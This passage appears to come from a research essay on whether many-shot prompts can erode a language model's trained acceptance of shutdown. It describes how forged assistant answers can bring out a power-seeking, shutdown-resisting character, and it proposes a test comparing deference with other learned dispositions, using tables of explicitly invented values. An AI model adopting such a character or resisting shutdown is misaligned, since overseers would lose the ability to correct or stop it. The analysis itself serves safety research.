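In the training runs that Anil and colleagues measured, post-training raised the intercept but left the exponent unchanged. By analogy, training a model to defer seems only to make another character less likely at the start, without changing whatever allows examples to bring that character out.

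Arora and colleagues' dark-triad results and Claude 2.0's shift on resource acquisition support the same conclusion. If deference is only a low prior on less deferential characters, anyone who can supply enough text can outweigh it, and because larger models learn faster, the problem could grow with scale.

This is a serious argument, but each step needs a qualification. The unchanged exponent was measured on insults and harmful requests, and Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning flattened such curves. The unchanged exponent is therefore a result of certain training methods in certain models, and developers could have trained models to accept shutdown in a way that had a different effect.

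The next step infers from the exponent that training changed only the prior. Suppose this is true of a model that follows the Bayesian law. Each shot adds 0.231 to the log odds of the character both before and after training, and training makes the character a thousand times less likely. The table shows what a researcher would measure.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| NLL with no shots | 13.8 | 20.7 |
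| NLL after 30 shots | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| Fall in NLL | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Share of the NLL removed | 50% | 33% |
| Slope on logarithmic axes at 30 shots | −1.0 | −0.5 |

Each shot has the same effect on the log odds in both columns. Yet the slope on logarithmic axes halves, because it measures the proportional fall in the NLL, and the trained model's NLL started higher. A researcher who fitted a power law around this point would report that training had made the model more resistant to examples.

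An unchanged exponent does not show that training has changed only the prior. If training raises the NLL by half at every number of shots, the exponent stays the same, but the absolute fall in NLL between any two points is also half as large again. Each shot therefore shifts the log odds more than it did before. Under the Bayesian law, a lower prior cannot do this alone, so something else must have changed, such as how strongly an in-character answer counts against the assistant. An unchanged exponent could thus accompany a change that makes contrary examples more powerful, which would be worse for a developer.

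### Every task follows the curve

Another objection is that the test proves too much, since harmless tasks and personas produce much the same curves as malevolent ones. If a smooth shift towards the demonstrated answer shows that a disposition is shallow, then every disposition that examples can change is shallow too, including a model's usual way of labelling sentences from financial news.

A defender of the argument can accept that all of an assistant's dispositions may give way to enough examples. A developer can tolerate a hundred examples changing how a model labels financial news, but wants the model's acceptance of shutdown to survive prompts that change nearly everything else. On this view, deference is too weak even if it is as robust as the assistant's other dispositions.

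That reply is fair, but claiming that deference has no special protection is weaker than calling it shallow, which suggests that it is more fragile than other things the model has learned. Supporting either claim would require comparing deference with those other things within one model, and a single curve can't provide that comparison.

### A hundred answers as evidence

The shots may also give the model a good reason to change its answer. Suppose a power-seeking speaker is 10% more likely than the usual assistant to give each answer in a prompt. A hundred such answers, if independent, favour the power-seeking speaker by 1.1^100, or nearly 14,000 to 1. Starting odds of 1 to 1,000 for that speaker would become about 14 to 1 in its favour. A model that still predicted the assistant's usual answer would be predicting the text poorly, and in-context learning is useful because of this same ability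 to follow a text.

The weakness of this defence is that the evidence is easy to fabricate, because the user writes the assistant's side of the conversation in a many-shot prompt. A person who found a hundred letters forged in their name would not adopt the opinions in them. Deference is useful only if an assistant's acceptance of shutdown doesn't depend on text that anyone can write. The success of the short warning tested on Claude 2.0 suggests that a model can discount such text when the prompt gives it a reason to.

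In an ordinary conversation, the model writes its own replies. Wolf and colleagues show that these replies count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so a user has to supply more text to outweigh them. A deferential assistant's own replies would therefore tend to keep it deferential. A prompt that contains both sides of the dialogue removes this effect, so results from such prompts may overstate how easily deference would erode in normal use.

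### A change that ends with the conversation

The shots don't change the model's weights, so their effect ends with the prompt. By contrast, the six weight updates that undid the Llama 2 chat model's refusals stayed in the model. If deference is a lasting disposition, one could reasonably say that many-shot conditioning temporarily overrides it without weakening it.

This is true of the disposition but not necessarily of the consequences. A model with access to tools can do lasting damage within a single context, and people who want to switch it off have to deal with whatever character it has at that moment, even if it would have complied with a shutdown command the next day.

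### Playing a part

The last step of the argument concludes that deference is shallow because the character survives. This assumes that a deeply deferential model would be unable, or at least very reluctant, to speak as one that isn't. But a novelist can write a convincing murderer, and a model that can't represent a power-seeking AI would be worse at writing fiction and probably at recognizing such a system. Given a hundred answers from one character, a deferential assistant might infer that its task is to supply the next and do so accurately, without any change in its own acceptance of correction.

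On this reading, the questionnaire measures how well the model portrays someone else. Han and colleagues' experiment with an agreeable persona partly fits this reading.

The best reply is that a language model produces its lines and its actions in the same way, one token after another. An actor who plays a murderer puts down the knife at the end of the scene because something other than the role controls what he does. But if a model with control of a real computer portrays an AI that resists shutdown, an accurate portrayal includes real resistance. Deference and portrayal are therefore compatible only if the assistant still controls what the character is allowed to do, and a yes/no answer can't show whether it does.

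In-character answers should become more likely with every shot if deference is only a low prior, and also if the model is playing a part. Neither view predicts a particular exponent, because on both views the exponent depends on how fast evidence about the speaker accumulates. Measuring the exponent alone therefore could not show which view is right.

### A comparison within one model

A better test would compare deference with other things that the same model has learned. One should be an arbitrary habit from post-training, such as a stated preference for even numbers that researchers have trained into the model for the purpose. Another should be a fact from pretraining, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun. For each, the researchers would write yes/no items in the same format and measure

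L(n) = ln[ P(contrary answer) / P(usual answer) ],

averaged over the items, after n shots that all give the contrary answer.

The quantity D = −L(0) is how much the shots must raise the log odds of the contrary answer to make it as likely as the usual one, and E(n) = L(n) − L(0) is how much n shots have raised them. The contrary answer becomes more likely than the usual one when E(n) exceeds D. In the model of Bigelow and colleagues, D equals −b and E(n) equals γn^(1−α).

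The next table uses invented values, with α at 0.5 in every row.

| What the shots contradict | D | γ | Crossover point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary trained habit | 6.9 | 1 | 48 shots |
| Deference with a low prior on alternatives and no other protection | 9.2 | 1 | 85 shots |
| Deference that also resists contrary examples | 9.2 | 0.5 | 339 shots |
| Pretrained fact | 11.5 | 0.5 | 529 shots |

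The two versions of deference have the same D without shots (9.2) and the same α, but the shots move them by different amounts. If E(n) were the same for deference as for the arbitrary habit, the training would have set only deference's starting point. If E(n) were much smaller, closer to its value for the fact, the training would also have made deference somewhat resistant to the shots.

The fact about the Earth's orbit may be easier to displace than the table assumes. Anil and colleagues mention a study by Freeman and colleagues (2023) whose results on learning incorrect facts from many examples differed from their own, so the curve for a fact may have a different shape. If a hundred false answers displaced this fact as readily as they displaced acceptance of shutdown, it would be hard to call deference shallow without also calling the model's knowledge of astronomy shallow.

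Several things could distort the comparison. Developers seldom disclose how much they trained a model to accept shutdown, so the researchers would have to train the arbitrary habit in several amounts and see which version gives a similar D. A prompt full of contrary answers might teach the model to reverse everything it says. To prevent this, when testing deference they could mix in factual questions with true answers, and when testing facts they could mix in ordinary questions about the model's habits with its usual answers. Statements about shutdown might also be weak signals of character, as the narcissism statements apparently were for Llama 3.1, and E(n) would then be small for reasons unrelated to training.

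The researchers might be able to address that last problem by adding a question after the shots. On one copy of the prompt, they could ask who most likely gave these answers, and on another, whether the assistant itself would accept being switched off now. If the model can't identify the speaker, the statements are poor evidence of who is speaking, and a small E(n) means little. If it names a power-seeking AI with near certainty and still accepts shutdown, it has identified the character without adopting it.
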